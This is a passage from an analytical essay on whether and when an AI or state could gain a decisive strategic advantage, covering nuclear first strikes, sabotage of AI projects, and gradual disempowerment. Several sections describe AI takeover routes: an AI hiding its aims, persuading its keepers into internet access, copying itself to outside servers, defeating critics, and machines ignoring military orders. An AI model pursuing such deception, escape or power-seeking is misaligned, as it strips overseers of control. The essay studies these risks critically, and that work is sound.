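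Some prominent people supported a policy of this kind, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had long been active in anti-war movements and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, and John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and an architect of American nuclear strategy. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post on a forecast of rapid AI progress, says that von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947 and win automatically. The post says the United States held back "because we weren't psychos", but it calls the logic "sound", since a country with nuclear weapons and the will to use them wins every conflict with a country that has none.

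The logic is less sound with 13 bombs. Dialogue Review mentions that bombing 20 Soviet cities would have been morally terrible, but in 1947 the United States didn't have enough bombs to hit that many. In the discussion of Grace's summary, one reader suggested that it could have attacked with the few it had and built more while the Soviet Union was still off balance. Another replied that without long-range missiles, bombers would have had to get past strong Soviet air defences, and that Stalin would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third thought that the United States would have found it very hard to keep its domination even if it had won. These are the opinions of forum commenters, but a successful strike would have had to get through, cripple a country that had survived the German invasion, and leave the attacker able to police the whole world.

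The United States did try to turn its nuclear monopoly into a world order by agreement. The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed to put nuclear technology, along with uranium and thorium mining, under a United Nations agency. The United States would have given up its bombs, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. The plan would have created something close to a nuclear singleton, but Stalin refused it because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

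Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the usual explanation for American restraint in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a preventive nuclear attack, and they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

They also had a lot to lose. If the United States had controlled, say, half of the world's resources, then by the calculation above it would have needed at least a 50% chance of winning if it valued resources in proportion to their amount, or 71% if it valued them by the square root of their amount. These figures don't count deaths on either side. A commenter on Grace's summary similarly said that the United States would probably have turned down an even chance between world hegemony and destruction, whereas an AI that didn't mind risk might have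 accepted it.

The United States never tested its nuclear advantage, so nobody knows whether it was decisive. If it was, the United States could have ruled the world and chose not to. If it wasn't, American restraint was partly a sensible response to weakness, and is much poorer evidence of what a state with a real decisive strategic advantage would do. The advantage probably wasn't decisive in 1946 or 1947, when the arsenal was tiny. By 1949 the arsenal was many times larger, but the monopoly was about to end.

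### Nobody can rehearse the attack

Today, a state that wanted to dominate the world would face rivals that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the same November 2025 interview, Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani argue that AI might help an attacker find and disable those weapons but could almost never make it confident enough to strike, partly because nobody can test such an attack on its real target. A single missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one submarine escapes, the attacker has probably lost any meaningful victory.

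If an attacker could rehearse against its rival's actual forces, 300 independent trials without a failure would let it be 95% confident that its method fails less than 1% of the time. But it would have to run those trials on its own forces or in a simulation, and the rival's forces may differ in ways it hasn't discovered. The rival also has a strong incentive to use decoys and other deceptions. Lalwani says the attacker couldn't be certain it had found every weapon unless it was certain it had seen through every deception.

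If advisers told an American president that an AI system knew with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, the president might not believe them. Even a president who believed them might not launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons because of it.

Pimpale (2026) replies in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could overcome these obstacles, because the main protection for nuclear forces is the expense of defeating them. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defending side can't afford to keep up. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then build surveillance and missile defences on a scale that nobody can afford now, while its rivals would still pay the old prices for new missiles and submarines.

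By his own figures, a tenfold saving would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile. In his example of a reversal, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold saving. Still, the leader might be so much richer than its rival that it could win a race at equal prices.

If weapons are cheap, an attacker can make up for their unreliability by buying more, but this helps less when they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose 20 missiles survive a first strike and each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping one. With one interceptor per missile, the chance of stopping all 20 is about 12%. With three per missile, it rises to 98%, provided that the interceptors fail independently. If there is also a 10% chance that the rival has found a trick that fools all of them, the figure falls to about 88%, and buying more interceptors can hardly improve it. A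 shared flaw like this is especially likely in an attack that nobody can rehearse. Pimpale may be right that AI will make disarming a rival affordable, but the attacker could still be badly wrong about whether it would work.

The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk. On this account, nuclear weapons mostly give a threatened state time, and the outcome depends on whether the state can use it. The post expects China to keep its deterrent because it can develop its own advanced AI and keep improving its defences. It expects Russia's position to slowly become untenable because Russia has a huge arsenal but very little ability to compete in AI. Smaller nuclear powers, it argues, would be even easier to overcome.

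How certain an attacker needs to be depends on what it cares about. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering "unacceptable damage" in return. Losing one city might be unacceptable to a democracy. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that an AI could spread its hardware widely and restore lost copies of itself from backups. It might accept losing 99% of its own side if the surviving 1% could rebuild unopposed.

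In reply, the post's author agreed that holders who tolerate risk or can rebuild easily need a much smaller lead before they will strike. Two holders with the same weapons and odds of winning could therefore decide differently. This makes Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument about the need for near-certainty more reassuring about cautious governments than about a misaligned AI.

### No alarm sounds when the threshold is passed

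The holder of a decisive advantage may not realize that it is strong enough to win, and its rivals may not either. The IAPS analysis points out that there is no discrete threshold for superintelligence at which the United States would automatically become supreme by arriving a week before China. The outcome depends on the gap between the two countries' capabilities, which can widen slowly without any event to mark when it becomes decisive.

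Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* makes the same point by comparing AI with the first Soviet atomic test. In the weeks after the 1949 explosion, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles that gave Washington physical evidence its monopoly had ended. Some senior officials still refused to believe it until they saw more intelligence. A state is unlikely to get such evidence when a rival first deploys a superintelligence, and even the rival's own government might take time to accept what it had. The article also expects any lead in hiding or finding nuclear forces to be short-lived and hard to judge at the time.

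If a state doesn't know how it compares with its rival, war could become either less or more likely. The state may decide that attacking is too dangerous. It may also build more weapons, spy more aggressively and adopt a more dangerous nuclear posture because it fears the worst.

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on how fast progress in AI turns into an advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. When the advantage develops faster than states adapt, there are periods in which a state is vulnerable and may not know it. This is especially likely if the leader uses AI to make better sense of information it already collects, since there would be no new factories or satellites to warn the other side. A leader that first has to build a large missile defence gives its rivals much more notice.

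A leader that pulls ahead quickly still faces some delays. Winter-Levy expects armed forces to need time for testing, new doctrine and new procedures even if the technology changes overnight. A government's advantage may disappear before it is convinced that the advantage is real.

### Sabotage before the advantage exists

Rivals that expect somebody to gain a decisive strategic advantage have a reason to act before it happens. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state racing for a strategic monopoly threatens the others whether or not it keeps control of its AI, so they would try to disable its project before completion. They might begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, if these failed, physically attack data centres. The paper calls this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the doctrine of mutual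 assured destruction, and claims it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a powerful state unable to acquire a foreign project might destroy it instead. But he thought AI research needed only a personal computer and would therefore be hard to monitor. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead describe a project with a huge computing facility that satellites could easily see. They say building it underground would cost much more and take several more years, leaving rivals plenty of time to interfere.

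*The Manhattan Trap* reaches a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want their country to race. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and know this, a rival has good reason to attack before the project finishes. A racing country could avoid this danger only if its rivals failed to see the importance of superintelligence, the project stayed secret, or the rivals thought they could win the race themselves. In the last case the race must be close, so the country is far from certain to win.

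This argument is persuasive about what rivals would want to do, but the lack of a clear threshold makes it difficult for them to decide when to do it. If they wait for proof that the leader is about to become supreme, they may be too late. Pimpale notes that sabotage works only before the leader has trained sufficiently capable systems. But an attack that early could start a war over a project that might never have worked.

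Delaney gives reasons both for and against expecting China to intervene as the United States increases its computing power. The increase might be so gradual that there is never an obvious moment to act. China might also fear American retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying American advances. But states routinely deter each other without saying exactly what would make them fight, and China could start with small acts of sabotage and see how the United States responded.

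He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months, and if that happens too, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is about 25%. Even if China were certain to attack successfully once it expected to lose its power, that chance would be only 42%.

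These are one analyst's guesses, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that MAIM is already the normal state of affairs. It seems safer to treat sabotage as a serious obstacle that a project might face before it gains the advantage. A successful attack would prevent anyone from gaining it, but after a failed one, the leader might use its advantage as soon as it had one, in case its rivals tried again.

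### Where Bostrom's scenario places the advantage

An AI that wanted to take over would also face many of these difficulties. Bostrom's four-phase scenario, outlined in the first section, describes how it might deal with them. The AI is strongly superintelligent by the end of the second phase, the intelligence explosion. While preparing in secret, it might persuade its keepers to give it internet access, then acquire money, computing power and human helpers, some of whom might not know who they were working for.

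The open phase begins when the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. If it is sure that nobody can interfere, it might start building on a huge scale and destroy humans' habitat in the process, rather than attack them directly.

Just before describing the four phases, Bostrom says that a project controlling the world's first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. He adds that the power lies more immediately in the system itself, which might assert itself against its makers and everyone else. He doesn't use the term for any particular phase, but these remarks put the advantage at the end of the second, before the AI has secretly acquired any robots or weapons. He reasons that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", since it could get whatever else it needed. One willing human accomplice would probably be enough to complete the preparations.

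The start of the open phase suggests a later date, because humans could still stop an AI that has to hide if they discovered it. At the end of the second phase, the AI can probably acquire the means to dominate the world, but it doesn't have them yet. On a strict reading of "sufficient", it might therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage only at the end of the third phase, when discovery no longer matters. On Bostrom's apparent dating, an AI could lose its advantage because a suspicious engineer turned it off in time. Lantern, the freight system in the first section, would on that dating have had the advantage well before it finished its cyberweapon.

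Bostrom largely assumes that the AI's preparations go well. He says the AI will not adopt a plan so stupid that present-day humans could foresee its failure. That is reasonable for a superintelligence, but it rules out only obvious mistakes. A plan may still depend on a fact the AI cannot check, such as whether a government has kept some of its weapons off every network. His conclusion is also conditional. He thinks a superintelligence would probably reshape the Earth to suit its goals if it had no intellectual peers and humans had not arranged effective safety measures in advance.

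The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* summarizes, doubts that intelligence would bring so much power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small improvement in the human brain gave our species enormous power over other animals. Davis answers that brains grew much more before humans appeared, with no such effect. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them, and perhaps the same would be true of a superintelligence and humans.

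This is a good reason not to infer power directly from intelligence, but a weaker reason to expect the AI to fail, because the elephant isn't trying to do anything about the mice. An AI that was trying to take control could look for the particular skills it needed. How far it got beyond the second phase would depend on whether it found them before somebody noticed.

### Winning and then governing

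A holder can also defeat its enemies and still not get its way. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had unquestionable technological superiority in Vietnam and over the Taliban in Afghanistan, but failed to impose its political preferences in either country despite many years of trying. He concludes that technological power doesn't turn into political power as simply as some accounts of AI dominance suggest.

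Both wars show that a military lead can be enough to destroy almost any target without being enough to make people obey. They don't show that a true decisive strategic advantage could fail, since the United States was not trying to rule either country whatever it took and never used its full strength. Superior weapons help less when the enemy lives among the population, can wait for years and cares more about the outcome. A holder with superhuman surveillance and persuasion might not have these problems, though its control would then depend on those abilities as much as on its weapons.

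A holder might also gain control without a decisive attack. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a state with a growing lead could demand one concession at a time, each too small to justify a nuclear war. The state might also outgrow its rivals until their governments collapsed. The post mentions the Soviet Union, which the United States never defeated in war but whose economy strained under the cost of competing with it. But nobody can be sure which small demand a frightened or humiliated leader will refuse, so a state that was steadily gaining control could still end up in the war it had been trying to avoid.

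An AI may not need obedience. Winter-Levy's examples concern a government that wanted to change how people lived and whom they supported. If an AI wants only land, energy and materials, it can treat people as an obstacle without trying to govern them. In Bostrom's scenario, humans may die at the start of the open phase, which would leave no guerrilla army to wear the AI down.

Killing all humans is an option only for an AI that can manage without them. Astral Codex Ten observes that the sooner hostile AI systems build their own industrial base, the sooner they can kill all humans "without the lights going out". Until then, they need people to run power stations, mine metals and repair machines, and those workers could refuse. An AI that took over before it had enough robots would have to govern people, as any other conqueror does, for at least a few years.

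## The point of no return as an earlier endpoint

People who want to prevent an AI takeover need to know how long they have to act, which may be less time than an AI needs to take control. In his 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should therefore try to predict the "point of no return", the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before an AI is "firmly in political control of the world".

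Kokotajlo was thinking partly about careers. If the point of no return is five years away, someone who starts six years of training in AI safety will finish a year too late, even if no AI takes over for another two decades. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about catastrophes in general. The effects of climate change, for example, arrive long after the decisions that cause them, so Ord would focus on the time when people can still act.

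Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could be too late while humans are still in charge. In one, a laboratory has a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to give it the right goals, and other developers will soon build and release their own. In another, weak AI systems make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but has made public debate so tribal that governments and AI companies will no longer listen to warnings.

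The confined AI might soon have a decisive strategic advantage. In the other two cases, the people trying to prevent a disaster have already lost, even if nobody has such an advantage. This helps explain why Kokotajlo wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had come to focus less on the advantage and more on points of no return. Asking when one faction could take over the world leaves out cases where people lose their chance to prevent a takeover before any faction is that strong.

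### Neutralizing the opposition

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how an AI might win without fighting anyone. An unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human goals, only has to neutralize its opponents, because delay then favors it. Kokotajlo described those opponents at the time as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who wrote blog posts.

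Suppose a company trains an AI using a safety method that doesn't work, and a few researchers say so. The AI can support the managers and officials who already believe the method worked and the critics are paranoid. If they win the argument, the company deploys the AI and gives it more responsibility, and each year it becomes harder to remove. Several unaligned AIs could all benefit from this even if they were rivals. Kokotajlo compares them to the European empires, which conquered other peoples while fighting each other.

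The essay is mainly about whether economic growth would give any warning. Christiano has proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could come before growth speeds up at all. To transform the economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products and build factories. But an AI that secretly directs a political faction could be worth having even at a million dollars a day. In one of his scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is far too expensive for most jobs, but is clever enough to neutralize its opposition.

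Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, added that technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo generally came before the growth they caused, and could even slow growth at first while businesses paid to adapt. In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because companies could develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product.

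Time may not favour the AI once its critics have lost. The company could replace it with a newer system that has different goals, or somebody else could discover the flaw. Suppose the AI needs eight years to become unstoppable, and each year there is a 10% chance that an unconnected engineer finds the flaw and has it shut down. The AI then has a 43% chance of lasting long enough. The original critics have passed their point of no return, since nothing they do makes any difference, but the takeover is still more likely to fail than to succeed.

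### Was European dominance settled by 1700?

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the expansion of Europe. By 1700, he writes, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. They also pushed around many coastal kingdoms they didn't rule. Yet world output was apparently still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually said to have started in 1760, and world growth didn't really pick up until about 1850.

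He concludes that Europe's rivals had probably passed their point of no return by 1700. In the year 1000 it was unclear whether Western or Eastern peoples, or neither, would dominate the world, but by 1700, in his view, "it was pretty clear", and non-Westerners could do little to change the outcome.

The point of no return is much clearer in hindsight. In 1700 the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb ruled most of India, the Qing dynasty ruled China, and Japan confined its Dutch traders to a small island in Nagasaki harbour. The East India Company won the battle of Plassey, which opened the way to its rule over Bengal, only in 1757, and Britain first went to war with China in 1839. Even in the East Indies, the Dutch of 1700 held only particular ports and islands, and large parts of the archipelago still had their own rulers.

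A fair test would use only what an observer could have known at the time and would include apparent winners who later lost. When the Mongols completed their conquest of China in 1279, Mongol rulers held lands from Korea to eastern Europe. An observer might reasonably have expected their dominance to last, but they lost China within ninety years.

The claim that people outside Europe could do so little is also doubtful. Japan began to industrialize rapidly after 1868 and never became a colony. The Qing emperor of 1700 had the wealth and the people to build an ocean-going navy, but he had no strong reason to build one because he didn't know what was coming. Whether he had passed a point of no return depends on whether "could have" refers to what he was able to do or to what he was at all likely to think of doing.

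The narrower claim, that an enormous shift in power can come before an economic boom, is better supported. Europeans conquered much of the Americas before world growth accelerated. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and says he takes seriously an objection Christiano raised to the precedent.

### When is it too late to catch a falling ball?

The blogger Zack Davis made a more general objection in a review of Kokotajlo's essay on the date of takeover. He argued that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions, so it depends on somebody's plan for changing the world and can't be found by looking at the world alone.

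His example was a ball with a mass of 1 kg that is falling to the ground. Nobody can say when it becomes too late to stop the ball without knowing what they have to stop it with. Suppose they have a net that breaks if the ball's momentum is too great. If the ball starts from rest and air resistance is negligible, its momentum after *t* seconds is

*p* = *mgt*,

where *m* is its mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². (Davis described the net's limit as a force, but the force of gravity on the ball stays the same as it falls, while its momentum grows.) A net that holds up to 49 kg·m/s will work as long as 1 × 9.8 × *t* is no more than 49, so the point of no return comes at 5 seconds. With a net twice as strong, it comes at 10 seconds.

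If the ball falls from 200 metres, it reaches the ground after about 6.4 seconds with a momentum of about 63 kg·m/s. The stronger net can catch it at any point in the fall, so there is no point of no return before it lands. Preparation time also matters, because if the weaker net takes two seconds to put in place, somebody has to start within three seconds. A person deciding which net to buy can't start by asking when the point of no return is, because the answer depends on the net.

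The same is true of Lantern, the freight system in the first section. After it copied itself to outside servers in March 2041, the company's engineers could no longer stop it by switching off their own machines. A government able to close every large data centre in its territory might still have stopped it a year later.

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with essentially all of this. He said he had defined the point relative to a "we", meaning a group or even a single person whose current influence over the future could shrink drastically. Another reader pointed out that the essay's first sentence defines the point by what "we AI risk reducers" can do.

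Davis was not satisfied, because he expected influence in the real world to be so complicated that there would probably be no usefully identifiable point at which people lost it. Someone who is pessimistic about AI should think that most of the loss has already happened. People lost some influence when OpenAI was founded, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on making AI safe, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. A future historian could date an AI takeover because it is a physical event, but the date of a point of no return depends on what the historian assumes people could have done instead.

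Kokotajlo answered that he had meant to measure the loss against the influence a group has now. Even if the group had far more influence five years ago, its point of no return is when it loses most of the influence it has left.

That deals with Wiener and the Greeks, but it can make the date depend on when the group calculates it. Suppose a group's influence halves every three years, and its point of no return comes when it has lost 90% of its present influence. If the group calculates the date in 2026, it gets about 2036, and if it recalculates in 2030, it gets about 2040. The point of no return is always about ten years away, even though the group is steadily becoming powerless.

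If influence falls suddenly, for instance when a company releases a system that nobody can recall, everyone who asks before the release will get the same date for the point of no return. Kokotajlo's idea works well for sudden losses of influence but badly for gradual ones. His essay allows for both, and mentions that control might be lost over several years and that this might already have begun. Davis complained that he treated this possibility as an afterthought.

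Some losses can also be reversed. A commenter on *AI timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" point of no return, when people could in theory still turn AI systems off but lack the geopolitical will to do so. The commenter objects that political will comes and goes, so it is unclear why its absence should count as a point of no return. It would count if the AI systems used the delay to make themselves impossible to turn off. Otherwise, a war or a serious accident might restore the will.

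### Losing control when nobody takes it

Humans could also lose control of the world without any single AI, company or state being able to seize it. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two processes by which this could happen. He thinks failure will probably look more like these than like the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

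The slower one comes from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. People want the police to prevent crime, but reported crime is easier to measure. Machine learning is very good at pursuing measurable goals because it can try many strategies and keep whichever scores best. An automated police force might therefore suppress complaints and hide its own failures. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money affects the world.

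For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct without help from more machines, which would have the same fault. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a definite moment when people generally agree that something has gone badly wrong.

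The other process ends more abruptly. Training favours systems that perform well, and an AI system that wants influence has good reason to perform well because it will then be given more responsibility. Developers who try to select systems that seem nice may only teach them to seem nice. Once such systems have spread through the economy, the police and the army, society may reach a point where it could not recover if many of them failed at once.

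Christiano expects the failure to come at a vulnerable moment, such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few systems would break down, the disturbance would spread, and other systems would have more to gain by securing influence in the aftermath than by continuing to behave well. The failure could also happen without visible destruction, if military leaders gave an order and the machines ignored it. Kokotajlo wrote in his review that some version of this second process was perhaps the most plausible route to disaster.

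In Christiano's account, the point of no return comes when society can no longer recover from a general failure, which may be well before the failure happens. No AI system needs to be capable of taking over the world by itself at that point. But the account assumes that AI spreads widely before the crisis. Christiano says that if progress were fast enough, his expectations would be closer to the usual picture.

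In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could lose control even if no AI sought power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems can't function without people. Workers earn about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

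If AI did nearly all of this work, companies and governments would have much less reason to care what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Any company or country that kept humans in charge might lose to competitors that didn't. Trying to repair one system could also weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies to support people who no longer had jobs, it would protect their incomes but make them dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

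Life might improve for a long time while this happened. Suppose AI systems direct 1% of economic activity, and their part grows by 15% a year while the human-directed part grows by 3%. After about 42 years, AI systems would direct half of all activity. The human-directed part would by then be more than three times its original size, and no single year would look like the moment of defeat. Kulveit and colleagues believe that the loss could become effectively irreversible, but they leave it to further research to identify the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

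If either account is right, people can lose control of their future without anyone ever holding a decisive strategic advantage. Saying that all the AI systems together hold one tells us little unless they can act together, because a large enough group can always force any outcome in theory, as the second section explained. They might learn to act together in Christiano's abrupt ending, and then the advantage would appear late in the process. But in Kulveit and colleagues' account, they might compete with each other indefinitely.

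A defender of the concept could say that this isn't a takeover, because nobody has taken control. That is reasonable if a takeover requires AI systems to gain control, not just humans to lose it. But under that definition, someone who watched only for AI systems that could take control might correctly predict that no takeover was coming, and still see humans permanently lose their say in what happens.

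### Would somebody end up in charge anyway?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique from August 2025, argues that the convincing versions of the story depend on misaligned AI or leave a small number of humans in power. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own capital and receive the income from it. Governments can also tax whatever AI systems earn. If humans still have most of the money, they will strongly influence the culture that AI systems produce for them.

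According to the critique, it is especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose control if their AI systems were aligned. There are few of them, and truthful AI advisers could warn them what was happening and help them reach an agreement. The critique's guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite technically solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

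This is a good objection to the claim that nobody would be in charge, but it offers little comfort to people who aren't leaders or owners. If a few leaders and owners could act together, they might come to hold the advantage themselves without having planned to seize it. Even for them, owning capital might not be enough protection. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

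In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of its authors replies that people might fail to cooperate even if each had a perfectly aligned AI representing them. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a superhuman diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to commit to threats. He says he isn't certain, and that the crux is whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together.

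In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he expects people to organize, resist and fight over AI. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by making customers withdraw their money.

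He is right that gradual change need not continue smoothly, but his criticism is somewhat too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that competition would put those who resist at a disadvantage. Jedlička's bank also suggests a danger in talking about points of no return. If people believe they have passed one and stop trying, they may lose influence they still had.

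The August 2025 critique adds that a gradual danger leaves time to respond, and that people will understand the problem much better once it begins and can use powerful AI to help solve it. Whether they can solve it depends on whether they still have the means to respond when they understand what is wrong. For example, a general strike can force a government to change course while the country needs its workers, but it will achieve very little after machines have taken over their jobs.

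## Decisive battles and what they decide

A battle has a date and usually a winner, whereas people can lose influence so gradually that nobody can date the loss. Military writers have long called a battle "decisive" when it settles something larger, such as a war or the fate of an empire. If an AI takeover includes an event like that, it might mark the moment of defeat better than the day the AI acquires its advantage. But military writers have never agreed on what a battle has to settle to count as decisive.

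### Different meanings of "decisive"

The military historian Cathal Nolan traces the disagreement to Herodotus, who in the fifth century BC praised the Greeks at Plataea for saving Greece from Persia, while other Greeks credited Marathon.

The English historian Edward Creasy popularized the phrase "decisive battle" with *The Fifteen Decisive Battles of the World* (1851). In his sense, a battle is decisive if later history would have been very different had the other side won. He took this criterion from the historian Henry Hallam, who said that the opposite result at Tours in 732, where the Franks defeated a Muslim army, would have "essentially varied the drama of the world". The Spectator's *Creasy's Decisive Battles of the World* (1951), a reprint of the magazine's original review, mentions Hastings among Creasy's choices, along with the Metaurus, where Rome destroyed a Carthaginian army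 in 207 BC. Creasy left out Cannae, Rome's worst defeat in the same war.

Anyone who applies this criterion has to guess what would have happened if the battle had gone differently, so it is easy to add battles to the list. Spenceley (2025), in *War Classics*, reports that an 1899 edition had four extra battles and a 1908 edition had eight. The criterion is also incomplete until someone specifies what the battle decided. Nolan accepts that Marathon was decisive for Athens, which would otherwise have fallen to the Persians, but not that all of Western civilization depended on it.

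The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz was more interested in the enemy's state of mind. The Forge's *Indecisive Blitzkrieg*, an article on battles that fail to bring political results, quotes his definition of war as "an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will" and concludes that a campaign succeeds if it convinces the adversary to accept a settlement. In *On War* (1832), Clausewitz wrote that even after one side had destroyed the other's army and occupied its country, the war wouldn't be over until it had also broken the enemy's will. Even then the result might not be final, because a defeated state often regards its defeat as temporary. By this standard, whether a battle was decisive depends partly on whether the losers accept the result.

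In *Defining and Achieving Decisive Victory* (2002), the strategist Colin Gray distinguishes three levels of decisive victory, and thinks a victory can be decisive at one level but not another. Roughly, a victory is operationally decisive if it settles a campaign, strategically decisive if it settles who wins the war militarily, and politically decisive if it brings the peace that the winner wanted. For example, American forces took Baghdad within three weeks of invading Iraq in 2003, but then spent years fighting an insurgency. Gray also uses the term "strategic advantage" for a result that falls short of decisive victory but may still be good enough for a government's purposes.

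An Israeli military definition of decisiveness comes closest to Bostrom's idea of an advantage sufficient for domination. The Israeli think tank JISS reserves "victory" for achieving a war's political objectives and "decisiveness" for combat. The army glossary it quotes defines decisiveness as breaking the enemy's power to resist effectively, so that "in the decision-maker's assessment" the conditions exist for achieving the mission. The winner still has to achieve the mission, and its assessment could be wrong. The definition differs from Bostrom's idea because it requires that the enemy's power to resist is already broken, whereas the holder of a decisive strategic advantage may not have attacked anyone yet.

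### Nolan's case against the decisive battle

Nolan calls a battle decisive only if it creates lasting strategic change and directly affects the political outcome of its war, according to The Daily Beast's *Do Even Famous Battles Ever Really Affect War's Outcome?* Few battles pass this test. In *The Allure of Battle*, Nolan (2017) argues that the winner of a major war usually wears down its opponent with greater reserves of soldiers and weapons. Napoleon won at Austerlitz in 1805 and Germany won at Kiev in 1941, but both later lost their wars. In *Do Generals Matter?*, Nolan (2019) says that the eventual winners suffered repeated defeats while they mobilized their societies and gathered allies.

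The historian Russell Weigley studied the period from 1631 to 1815, which was famous for its set-piece battles. In a passage from his book quoted in Modern War Institute's *Cathal J. Nolan, The Allure of Battle*, he calls it "an age of prolonged, indecisive wars", which supports Nolan. However, The Conversation's *Can Wars No Longer Be Won?* presents Weigley as believing that a single clash routinely decided wars in those years.

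Nolan's argument has limits, some of which he states himself. According to RealClearHistory's *How Wars Are Won and Lost* (2017), he accepts that quick and complete victory sometimes happens. He also treats classical and medieval warfare as different in character, so his main case excludes Hastings and Cannae, although he often cites Cannae as an example. *Book Review*, a journal's assessment of his book, calls it "a bit of a stretch" to describe most wars as attrition. Armies wear each other down largely by fighting battles, so a long war of attrition can still include a battle that changes its outcome.

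A more important limit for AI takeover is that Nolan writes about opponents of roughly similar strength, and he says this parity makes wars between great powers long. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage has no such opponent. Nolan's evidence is a warning to a state or AI system that mistakenly believes it has this advantage, because the losers in his examples also began with impressive victories and great confidence in their methods.

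### What a battle does to the balance of strength

A battle can create superiority that didn't exist before. On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and Israel controlled the sky for the rest of the Six-Day War. In an AI takeover, a decisive blow could likewise create the decisive strategic advantage. For example, an AI system might seize most of the world's computing power, as in the route Takahashi describes, or wreck every rival AI project in one night.

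A battle can also reveal superiority that one side already had. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when states disagree about their relative strength, and end when fighting has brought them to agree. When Prussia went to war with Austria in 1866, its infantry already had breech-loading rifles that fired several times as fast as the Austrians' muzzle-loaders, but many observers expected Austria to win. Prussia's victory at Königgrätz on 3 July proved them wrong, and Austria accepted preliminary peace terms 23 days later. An AI system could reveal its superiority in a similar way by disabling one country's army for an hour and telling other governments that it could do the same to them.

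A battle can turn superiority into control. Few people doubted in 2003 that the United States was stronger than Iraq, but its army still had to defeat the Iraqi forces that stood between it and the places it wanted to occupy. An AI would likewise turn superiority into control if it seized command networks, power stations and factories, and used drones against anyone who tried to retake them.

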